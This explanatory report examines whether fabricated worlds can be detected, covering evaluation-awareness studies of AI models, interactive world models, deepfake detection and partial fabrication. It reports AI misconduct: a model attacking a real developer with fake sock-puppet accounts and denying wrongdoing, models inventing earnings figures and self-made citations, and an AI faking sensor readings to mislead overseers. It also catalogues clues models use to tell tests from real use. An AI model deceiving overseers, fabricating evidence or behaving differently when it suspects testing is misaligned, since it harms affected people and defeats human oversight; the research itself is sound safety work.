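Even a "yes" means only that a careless or underpowered simulator might fail. Since a real computer can also fail, the sensible question is how far a result should change the person's mind. Suppose they have some initial odds that their world is fake, and then a test gives the verdict "real". With p(t) and q(t) as before, the chances of that verdict in the real world and in a simulation, they should multiply the odds by

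q(t) / p(t)

For example, if the real world passes a test 99% of the time and simulations pass it half the time, one pass cuts the odds of a simulation roughly in half. Ten passes on independent tests of the same quality make the odds about a thousand times smaller.

A perfect simulation would produce every test result with the same probability as reality, so q(t) / p(t) would always be 1, and no amount of testing would give the person more reason to rule out such a simulation than they had at the start.

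## How well do AI systems recognise simulated environments?

Nobody has placed people in a simulation built by a superintelligence, but developers routinely place AI models in simulated environments. For example, to learn before release whether a model would leak a secret or sabotage a rival, they invent an office with imaginary staff and documents and watch what the model does. A model's recognition that such a situation is a test is called evaluation awareness, and researchers can measure it.

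These measurements can show what reveals a fabrication and how detection depends on the relative abilities of the two sides, but not how well people would detect a superintelligence's work, because here people create the environment and the AI tries to detect it. Unlike people, the models mostly see text. They have also learned that people constantly test AI models, whereas someone waking up at home has no reason to expect a fake. Testers can also rewind a model and try again, which they cannot do with a living person.

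### Telling a test from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models distinguish tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to identify the tests. The team scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. The top score was 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI used tools to carry out a task.

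Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Because a question that works well on one model can be nearly useless on another, they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, whereas Needham's team had asked every model the same five. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 this time, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, and the new ones cannot be used to tell whether models now do better than people.

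The models' ratings depend partly on writing style. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied which AI had written the replies in real conversations, and the choice of AI accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. Models from all three companies rated the replies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the most typical of real use.

An AI system can recognise that a task comes from a test even when the task is lifelike. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost never judged that certain programming and office tasks were meant to measure its performance. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it attributed more than 89% of them to a test, presumably because it recognised the style of published tests.

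### Suspicion without prompting

In these experiments, someone asks the model whether it is looking at a test, but a person in a fabricated flat would have to think of the question themselves. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often the suspicion comes up unprompted. Li and colleagues report that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, privately considered that it might be in a test. The suspicion was most common in scenarios on topics such as resisting shutdown. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model seemed more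 aware of tests than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published a larger comparison, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, in which another AI invented every response from the computers and websites involved, and measured two different suspicions.

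In only 2% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was secretly a test of its conduct, although when asked afterwards it identified such a test 45% of the time. Newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often and also behaved better. Mythos 5 tried to send malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, whereas three newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at noticing tests.

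The other suspicion, that the computers' responses were fabricated, was correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated this in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other six models in under 10%. Most models stated more often that the websites were real than that they were simulated.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned being tested. But when the researchers showed it a simulated transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic, it chose the real one about 99% of the time. Its visible reasoning was sometimes incomplete, so it may have suspected a test in reasoning the researchers could not read. It may also have noticed the difference only because they asked.

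### Which clues give a simulation away?

In an early case, testers hid an out-of-place sentence in a long set of documents and asked Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model did, and remarked that someone might have "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Placeholder names and events timed to suit the story are similar giveaways. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 once decided that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was fake because its contents seemed to be made up as the model asked for them.

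Such clues can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models about a real programmer whom Mythos 5 had attacked in an earlier test with real internet access. The models often gave bad reasons for thinking that the programmer was part of the exercise:

- The project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many programmers now use.
- The programmer's profile invited contributions, which looked like bait.
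- Changes to the project went through within about a minute, which looked scripted.
- The number of downloads was low and suspiciously uniform.
- The computer's clock said it was 2026, which was correct.

Mythos 5 even took the agreement of independent sources on the dates as a sign of simulation. Anyone who treats both contradictions and consistency as evidence of simulation will never be convinced that the world is real.

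In one of the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and took a simulated website for the real one. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, which are practically impossible to forge without a secret key. Mythos 5 checked GitHub's certificate, found it genuine and concluded that the site must be real. The simulator didn't need to forge a certificate, because it also wrote the result of the check. Claude Opus 5 considered this possibility in another run. Mahadev's test fails in the fabricated flat because the simulator writes the result of that test too.

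Some models have taken the real internet for a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic investigated hacking exercises in which it had told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. During the incident, Mythos 5 followed 72% of its actions by calling the results simulated, and only about 1% by clearly saying they came from a real system. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. Another Claude model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and later realised its mistake.

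Anthropic attributes these errors partly to biased reasoning, because a model that thought its targets were simulated could carry on with its task. The instructions had also led the models to expect a simulation. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but explained it away in context, like the headset wearer who decided his missing hand must be outside his view. A person in the flat would probably make the opposite error, since they would start out sure their home was real.

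### Making the tests more realistic

Testers want models to behave as they would in real use, so they have tried to remove clues that reveal a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues worked with Petri, a tool in which one AI model (the fabricator) plays the user and the computer systems that a second model (the observer) deals with. In their method, the fabricator drafts its next move, and a copy of the observer explains how to make it look more like real use. The fabricator then revises the draft, and another copy of the observer chooses the more convincing version. This is a practical procedure similar to the loop in the regularity lemma.

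They measured success by showing the observer a simulated transcript and a real one, and counting how often it judged the simulated one more realistic. An observer who could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models:

| Fabricator | Observer | Fooled before refinement | Fooled after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
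| Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |

The fabricator almost always failed against a stronger observer. It also usually failed against an equally capable one, which suggests that noticing a fake was easier than making one. Only the weakest observer, Haiku 4.5, usually got the answer wrong. After refinement it was wrong 83% of the time, too often for guessing, so it could tell the two kinds of transcript apart but had a mistaken idea of what real use looks like.

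The observer's ability mattered more than the fabricator's. Before refinement, Sonnet was fooled 10% of the time when Sonnet 4.6 was the fabricator, and only 12% when the stronger Opus 4.7 was. But the two fabricators are fairly close in ability, and a superintelligence would be much further ahead of people than Opus is of Haiku.

The simulated transcripts also often involved dramatic dilemmas, which are rare in real use, so a model could recognise them by their subject. To check this, Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations with the opening requests from 50 real programming sessions and compared each simulation with the original. With either refinement or more realistic software alone, the simulations fooled Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 less than 20% of the time, so the simulated surroundings must have been recognisable too.

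The more realistic software was a real programming tool of the kind people use with these models. In programming tests, running the observer inside it raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 was fooled from 9% to 21%, and the rate for GPT-5.5 from 0.1% to 3%. Adding refinement raised GPT-5.5's rate to 9%. But refinement also made the simulations drift from what the testers wanted to investigate, especially with GPT-5.5, whose feedback often ignored the purpose of the test. A deceiver would face a similar conflict if it wanted its victim to do something unusual, because the most believable events often don't require the victim to do anything.

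Some methods produce simulations that are closer to real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a simulation that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real data. It imitated only one kind of programming environment, so it had fewer details to get right than Petri's varied scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two other projects that resemble partial fabrication, because they start with records of real conversations and fabricate only what comes next. In one of them, run by OpenAI, models suspected a test about as rarely as they do in real use.

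### Could people fool a superintelligence?

Some AI researchers have proposed training an AI in a series of nested simulations, so that it could never be sure it had reached the real world and might behave well in case its makers were still watching. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives three arguments that a superintelligence would know when it had got out.

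An AI could look for three differences between the real world and a simulation. The first is size and detail. The real world contains far more computing power than the AI needs, unlike a small simulation. The second is causal history. The real world contains a plausible explanation of where the AI came from, including simple physical laws and the apes that evolved under them. The laws of the computer game *Minecraft* could never have produced the AI, so an AI living there could infer that someone had put it there. The third is how the world responds to the AI. If the AI made a brilliant trade on a stock market, people might make a billion trades in response over the next day. The AI's makers could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that reflected human thought.

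The third reason is weaker if the makers already have AI of roughly human ability. If each trade takes a minute of thought, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need between ten weeks and 190 years to produce all the trades, based on Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power. The supercomputer would need about 17 hours if a minute of thought took only as much computation as a large language model uses to produce a minute of ordinary speech. The makers could also pause the AI in the simulation until the trades were ready. But if one model produced all the trades, they might share a recognisable style, as the replies in Li and colleagues' experiment did.

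The makers could also fake the results of the AI's checks and insert false memories. The AI could respond by factoring a large number and using the factors in many later calculations. If the factors were wrong, the errors would spread, and the makers would have to find and correct every one without the AI noticing. To do that, they would need to understand its mind extremely well. Researchers' current methods are much cruder. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed how a model behaved in safety tests.

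People who understood an AI well enough to fake the results of all its checks might not need to fool it, because they might be able to predict its behaviour by examining it directly. But predicting a mind's behaviour could be harder than deceiving it.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies concedes that a superintelligence might still wonder whether beings outside the universe had simulated everything, but sees no reason for it to think that those beings would want it to spare us. The book's case against smaller, human-made simulations is strong as long as the makers control only what the AI sees, because they would be weaker than the AI, and fabricators in Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments did worst when they were weaker than the observer. The makers' best chance would be to alter the AI's memory and reasoning, which a superintelligence could not count on being able to do to a living person.

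## How convincing are the environments that AI can generate today?

The simulated offices in which developers test AI models are mostly text. To fool a person, a simulator would have to produce sights and sounds that change as the person moves. Interactive world models are the AI systems that come closest to this. A world model predicts or generates an environment's responses to actions, and an interactive one does so quickly enough for someone to explore the environment like a video game.

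### Predicting the next frame

An ordinary video game has two parts. One keeps a list of facts, such as where each door is and whether it is open, and updates the list when the player presses a button. The other part draws a picture from the list. Most interactive world models have no such list. Developers train them on videos paired with records of what the player did, and the model generates each new frame from the frames and actions before it. In symbols, it learns the probability distribution

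q(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ)

where oₙ is the nth frame and aₙ is the action that leads to it. The model draws a frame from this distribution, adds it to the history, takes in the next action and repeats the process.

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, used this method to imitate the 1993 shooting game *DOOM*. They trained an AI agent to play the real game and recorded its play. They then retrained Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, on 70 million examples from the recordings. Their system, GameNGen, predicted each frame from the previous 64 frames and key presses. It produced 20 frames per second on a single chip, at 320 by 240 pixels. Players could open doors, shoot monsters and lose health, although nobody had programmed the rules into it.

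The first of the method's two weaknesses is that errors build up. Each frame the model generates becomes part of its next input, so a small fault in one frame makes the next slightly worse. In an early version of GameNGen, the picture deteriorated badly within about 30 frames even if the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues largely solved this by adding random noise to the frames during training, so that the model learned to correct faulty input. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) still describes such errors as a long-standing obstacle and lists added noise among several remedies.

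The other weakness is memory, because GameNGen's history of 64 frames covers only 3.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. The model kept track of health and ammunition for much longer because the screen displays both numbers, so it could copy them from one frame to the next. It had to guess anything that was no longer visible. For example, if a player kept shooting at nothing, an enemy might appear, because in the recordings the agent usually shot when enemies were present. Doubling the history from 32 frames to 64 hardly improved the pictures.

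### Watching a copy and playing one

Valevski and colleagues showed ten people short clips of GameNGen beside clips of the real game and asked which was real. The raters chose correctly 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also used three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, to test whether accumulated errors made the fake easier to spot. In those 150 comparisons, the raters were right half the time.

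The researchers, who knew the system's faults, could often recognise the real game after a few seconds of play. A player can turn away from a monster and back again to check whether it is still there, while someone watching a clip sees only what another player chose to look at.

Longer exposure also helps a viewer who only watches. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time about each 3.2-second clip and their mistakes are independent. If they watched 101 clips from the same source, or about five and a half minutes of video, and went with their majority verdict, they would be right about 98% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, since a person who misjudges one clip may misjudge the next for the same reason. Still, near-chance results on clips of a few seconds are weak evidence of how long a simulated environment would fool someone living in it.

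### The systems of late 2026

World models have improved a great deal since GameNGen. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced *Genie 3*, a Google DeepMind model that generates a world from a written description instead of copying one game. They wrote that its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. But according to TechSpot, Google later said at a conference for game developers that the current version could keep a world consistent for around a minute, and the first release for only a few seconds.

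Google DeepMind released a preview of Genie 4 in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. The user can walk around, type a request for rain or a new character, and hear matching sound, including speech. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* lists its output as 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames per second. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes Genie 4's closest rival.

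| System | Year | Picture | Frames per second | Length of a session | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | 2024 | 320 × 240 | 20 | Several minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| Genie 3 | 2025 | 720p | 24 | Up to 3 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Genie 4 | 2026 | 720p | 24 | A few minutes | Up to 2 minutes |
| GWM Worlds 2 | 2026 | 720p | 24 | No preset limit | Recent frames, the first frame and a description |

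The three-minute limit for Genie 3 comes from Google's *Genie 4 is now available*, which recommends Genie 3 for longer sessions. Other systems have similar specifications. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) reports 720p at up to 20 frames per second on a single graphics processor. Mint's *Meet Happy Oyster* reports that Alibaba's Happy Oyster model allowed one minute of free exploration at 480p when it launched.

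Runway's GWM Worlds 2 can run indefinitely because it discards old frames as new ones arrive, but this also limits its memory. It always keeps the first frame and a written description of the scene, so a wet street lined with brick buildings should still look like one after ten minutes. If the player passed a particular doorway nine minutes ago and the description doesn't mention it, however, the model has no record from which to rebuild it. Runway acknowledges that long-term memory is imperfect and that very quick turns can degrade textures and shapes.

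Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists limitations that would be especially noticeable in the fabricated flat. Objects can change or drift, especially in longer sessions. Text is often legible only if the user supplied it in the description, so the writing on the book spines and the letters on the doormat might be gibberish. The model also cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so it could generate a believable flat, but the owner would soon notice that it wasn't theirs.

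### Coming back to the same place

Developers have tried several ways to extend a model's memory. World Labs' RTFM model stores each frame with the camera's position. When the user returns to a place, the model retrieves frames from nearby positions, however old they are. *ReWorld* (2026) compresses its history into a fixed-size memory and could still regenerate the starting view after a 64-second trip out and back.

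*World-T3* (2026), from Meta, stores what the camera has seen by adjusting some of the model's parameters while it runs. When tested on returning to places the camera had already seen, the model scored 18.3 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy, compared with 13.5 for the best earlier model. The typical error in a pixel fell from about 21% of the full brightness range to about 12%, which is a large improvement but still far from an exact copy. Some of the remaining error may come from the camera pointing in slightly the wrong direction, which shifts the whole picture.

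*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models' memory of a scene separately from their steering. It gave every model the same 600 recorded tours of 33 computer-generated places, and the models had to generate only the last turn of the camera. In some tours the camera returned to a view it had already shown, and in others it saw the same objects from a new position. The models could often reproduce an earlier view, but they generally did worse when they had to work out how the same objects looked from a new position.

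A model can also produce sharp images but have poor memory. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) compared five models on scenes viewed from behind a character, and the model that ranked first for visual quality came fourth for memory.

### What happens out of sight

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether events in generated worlds continue when nobody is looking, as a real kettle keeps heating while its owner is in another room. In one example, a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away. By the time the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed.

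Across 9,600 videos from 23 models, the most common failure was that the event stopped while it was off camera, so the cat was still on the floor when the camera returned. In other cases the cat vanished, appeared somewhere unexpected, split into two or stayed in the picture by moving with the camera. Larger models were not reliably better. The 14-billion-parameter version of a model called Wan scored slightly lower than the 1.3-billion-parameter version for the state of returning objects, at 0.62 compared with 0.66 out of 1.

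A longer memory would not fix this fault by itself. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that most memory systems store what was visible, but a simulated world must also track what changed off-screen. A model that stored the kettle's appearance perfectly would still show it cold when its owner returned to the kitchen, even if it should have heated up in the meantime.

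A more promising approach is to keep a list of facts about the simulated world, as ordinary games do. 机器之心's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026) describes a system from Ant Group, Westlake University and Zhejiang University in which conventional code tracks every object, the rules of motion and the camera. The code draws a rough sketch of the scene, which an AI model turns into realistic pictures. The developers demonstrated a car race that ran for 30 minutes without a cut or a reset.

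One race is weak evidence about worlds in general, because a racing game needs few rules and the player can do little except steer. Still, the approach removes an important obstacle, since code can keep a kettle heating for as long as the computer runs. But someone has to write rules for whatever the observer might do, such as putting the kettle in the fridge, wedging a door with it or pouring the water over a plant. A purely generative model at least responds in some way to actions that no programmer foresaw.

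### Laws of physics or familiar patterns

Generated events must also look physically right. The main test, Physics-IQ, compares AI-generated videos with films of 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes about to fall. The experimenters filmed each experiment twice from three angles. The test measures where and when things move, and a model scores 100% if its video differs from the real one by no more than the two real takes differ from each other (*GEOPHYS*, 2026).

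In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found flaws in the test and revised 57.6% of its samples. When they compared six models, the corrections changed the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs, so older rankings deserve little trust. In September 2026, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported that the best of 17 models scored 45.5% on the revised version. A month later, the interactive model Odyssey-3 Pro scored 66.1, according to *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени* (2026). The two results may not be comparable, because some models start from a single frame and others from three seconds of video.

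These scores are only a rough guide to whether a person would notice anything wrong. The test penalises a video in which a ball rolls left instead of right, even if an observer would accept either direction. A video could also score well overall and still include a brief impossibility that anyone would see, such as a spoon passing through a cup.

To cope when an observer does something absent from its training videos, a model needs to have learned the laws of motion, not just how things usually look. In a 2025 study with simple moving shapes, Bingyi Kang and colleagues found evidence that models learn only the usual appearances. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares tended to turn a blue ball into a square, because it gave colour priority over shape when matching its training examples. *Apple-π* (2026) tested realistic scenes and found that models generally did worse when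 several physical laws applied in succession, as when a falling object hits another and sets it moving. They also did worse on filmed scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

Other results suggest that the models learn more physics than their videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that signals inside video models could be used to tell whether a scene was physically plausible, even when the models' own videos broke the same physical laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) trained six models on videos of a hanging object during an earthquake. The models learned a higher-order law of motion, which involves rates of change such as acceleration, without any training aimed specifically at physics. But they failed to make the object swing when given only one starting frame, possibly in part because a single frame shows where an object is but not how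 fast it is moving.

The models therefore seem to have learned some real regularities, but they apply them unreliably. A simulator could use the internal signals to improve its output, for example by generating several continuations and showing the most plausible one. *GEOPHYS* tests a method like this. But generating extra versions takes more computation, and an interactive model running at 24 frames per second has only 42 milliseconds for each frame.

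### Faces, voices and conversation

People are poor at recognising synthetic faces and voices in short tests. A meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) covered 56 papers and about 86,000 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio.

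Results differ between experiments, partly because the quality of the fakes differs. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) asked 315 people to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated, and they were right 48% of the time. A second group of 219 people, who first learned what faults to look for and received feedback after each answer, reached 59%. Kimberly Mai and colleagues (2023) found that 529 listeners identified synthetic speech correctly 73% of the time, but the recordings came from older software. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) tested newer voice clones, and listeners judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

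Fakes could be harder or easier to detect in the flat than in these experiments. The participants knew that some of the material was fake, whereas a person at home isn't looking for fakes, which is one reason frauds with cloned voices succeed. But the participants mostly judged strangers from a single picture or a few seconds of sound and could not question them, whereas someone who hears their sister's voice can compare it with how she has sounded for decades.

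Live conversation gives people more chances to spot an AI, but AI can pass for human there too. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had each participant exchange typed messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt the personality of a shy young person familiar with internet slang, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time.

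The experiment covered only short, typed conversations between strangers, so the result may not extend to an AI that impersonates someone's friend.

A simulated person must also reply quickly to be convincing in face-to-face conversation. Runway's *Our Research* describes an animated character that listens and replies with matching lip movements, gaze and gestures in high-definition video. It computes each frame in 37 milliseconds, which is fast enough for smooth movement, but it starts to answer 1.75 seconds after the other person stops speaking. People typically leave a gap of about 0.2 seconds. Voice-only systems can be faster, and in 2024 OpenAI reported an average of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o. On a video call, someone might blame the longer delay on a bad connection, but that explanation wouldn't work if the simulated person appeared to be in the same room.

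### From the screen to a whole body

Almost all the AI-generated environments measured so far appear on ordinary screens, whose edges reveal that they are screens. A headset removes the edges but needs much higher resolution. *Resolution limit of the eye* found that people can see detail up to about 94 pixels per degree of their view. A 720p picture stretched across 100 degrees provides only about 13 pixels per degree.

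Headsets are closer to the limits of human vision, although no single device yet does everything well. In 2025 Meta demonstrated a prototype with 90 pixels per degree, but its field of view was only 33 degrees wide. Another Meta prototype covered 180 degrees, close to the full width of human vision, with about 30 pixels per degree. Most headsets also focus at one fixed distance, so a wearer's eyes don't refocus between a hand and a far wall as they normally would.

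Filling the whole field of view at 94 pixels per degree would take roughly 230 million pixels per frame. At 90 frames per second, a common rate for headsets, that is about 900 times as many pixels per second as Genie 4 produces. Drawing fine detail only where the wearer is looking would save most of this work, but the model would then have to react to every eye movement. Headset designers usually aim to update the picture less than 20 milliseconds after a head movement. Google lists camera latency among the problems it has not yet solved.

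AI may already be able to meet the lower standard set by the experiment in which headset wearers mistook a recorded room for the present. Current world models produce a sharper and smoother picture than that headset showed. In a generated room, unlike in the recording, nearby objects could also shift correctly against the background when the wearer moved. But the generated room would have to match the real one the wearer had just walked into, and Genie 4 is not accurate enough to do that.

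None of these world models generates touch, warmth, smell, taste or the sense of balance. Users mostly explore with a keyboard, a mouse or typed instructions, so they can walk forwards or ask for a door to open, but they can't feel along a shelf for a key. Gloves and treadmills can imitate some sensations of grip and walking, but users know they are using them. Google DeepMind also says that accurately simulating several independent characters in a shared environment is an unsolved problem, which would rule out convincing group scenes such as a family dinner.

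The largest gap may be in how long the environments stay consistent. Genie 4 manages two minutes, about a five-thousandth of a week. Someone who lived in the flat for a week would expect the milk to go sour, the bin to fill up and their sister to remember what they told her on Monday. Code can store such facts indefinitely, as the 30-minute race suggests, but the race tested this with a car and a track, not with the thousands of household objects that one person handles every day.

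## Would an AI need a simulated world to deceive people?

An AI could avoid most of the difficulties of simulating a world by falsifying only the information needed to deceive people. For example, an AI running a chemical plant could try to convince its overseers that an overheating reactor is safe by changing one number on the control room display, rather than placing each overseer in a fabricated control room.

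### What partial fabrication saves

Full sensory replacement is the only kind of complete simulation that could deceive a living person. Partial fabrication usually needs far less:

| | Full sensory replacement | Partial fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Every sense, in real time, for as long as the deception lasts | A face and a voice, a document or a column of numbers |
| Physical access | The person's body, and probably surgery | A data connection |
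| Knowledge | Whatever the person knows and can check about their surroundings | Whatever the person knows and can check about the forged item |
| Risk of discovery | A fault anywhere in the simulation, or someone outside who finds the body | A fault in the forgery, or anyone who compares it with something real |

A thermometer that reports every second produces about 31.5 million readings a year, and a phone could generate plausible fake ones in a few seconds. Forging a video call takes much more computation, but only for the length of the call.

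The difference in physical access may matter even more. To replace the senses of a hundred overseers, the AI would have to seize them, connect their brains to its computers and keep their bodies alive. An AI that could do all this would already have physical control of the overseers, so it would have little reason to deceive them.

With partial fabrication, the AI also doesn't need to know much about the people it deceives. It doesn't have to reproduce the taste of the overseers' coffee or the pens in their desks, because those are real. It only has to know what temperature the overseers expect to see and what the neighbouring instruments show.

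Partial fabrication can be worse for the deceiver than a full simulation only in being easier to discover. For example, an engineer with a hand-held thermometer can expose a false temperature reading. If a forged call gives its victim 20 chances to notice a fault, with a 1% chance of noticing each time, it has about an 82% chance of going undetected. If there is also a 10% chance each day that someone checks the story by other means, a forgery that gets through the call has a 48% chance of lasting another week and a 4% chance of lasting a month. Partial fabrication therefore works best when the victim will quickly do something they can't undo, such as sending money.

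### A meeting full of fake colleagues

In January 2024, Hong Kong police learned of a fraud against the engineering firm Arup. A finance employee had joined a video call that appeared to include the firm's chief financial officer and several other colleagues. Police told reporters that everyone else on the call was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube to imitate the real people. The employee sent them HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

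The employee had been suspicious at first but, Dezeen reports, felt reassured after seeing people who looked and sounded like familiar colleagues. Agreement among several colleagues is normally better evidence than one colleague's word, because a fraudster would have to corrupt each of them separately. On this call, the same fraudsters had faked all the colleagues, so their agreement was no better evidence than one colleague's word.

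Fortune (2024) reports that the employee discovered the fraud by checking with the company. The fraudsters controlled the call but not Arup's headquarters, so checking before the first transfer would have stopped them.

In a similar case in Singapore in March 2025, a finance director paid out about US$499,000 after a video call with fake executives, according to police. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, the director became suspicious and contacted the bank in time for the police to recover the first payment.

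### Invented reviewers and invented sources

People planned both of those frauds and used AI as a tool. In July 2026, an AI system invented people on its own initiative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was giving seven models a hacking exercise on simulated company networks, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

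One account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. When another user called the code malicious, Mythos 5 denied wrongdoing, replaced it with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accident. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that only human vigilance had stopped the attempts in several cases.

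The Arup fraudsters had to imitate people the employee knew. Mythos 5 instead invented strangers, so the maintainer had no memories of them that could expose a mistake. The accounts also needed only text.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Faulty instructions had sometimes led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also took such actions in some runs with complete instructions.

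Mythos 5 often told itself that the maintainer was part of the exercise. To test whether this explained its conduct, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model from its own summary of its work, with simulated replies in place of the internet. They made up to 16 edits to the summary, each saying that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 trials. The model may have recognised that the replays were simulated, so they don't prove that it would knowingly attack a real person. But they make an honest mistake about the maintainer a less likely explanation for its conduct.

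An AI whose job is to report to people can deceive them even more easily. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an OpenAI model that could not retrieve some earnings figures, so it made them up and presented them as data from the source its user had requested. Anyone who looked up the real figures could have caught this. In another case, a model had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, but the user wanted a source, so the model uploaded its own file and cited it without telling the user. Anyone who followed the citation would have found a file that seemed to confirm the answer, because the model had supplied both.

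### A diamond that only looks safe

An AI may also produce false evidence without wanting to deceive anyone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how with a thought experiment about a diamond in a high-security vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

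An AI that guards a diamond and ranks plans by how the video looks will usually choose plans that keep thieves out. But the video would look just as good if a thief took the diamond and someone put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the AI may choose a plan that allows the theft and fakes the video.

Christiano and colleagues agree that it would be sensible for the owners to install more cameras, but they don't want to depend on this because a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool every sensor. They also think it is dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI.

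A better sensor might make tampering with it harder than guarding the diamond. For example, a chip inside the diamond could use a secret key to respond to a new random challenge every second, which a picture of the diamond could not do. But a thief might be able to remove the chip and leave it behind, and then the responses would show only that the chip was still there.

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is safe. If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will show a picture instead of the diamond, it must contain information about the tampering. They imagine training an additional part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions using that information. People would train the reporter on simple cases whose answers they already know.

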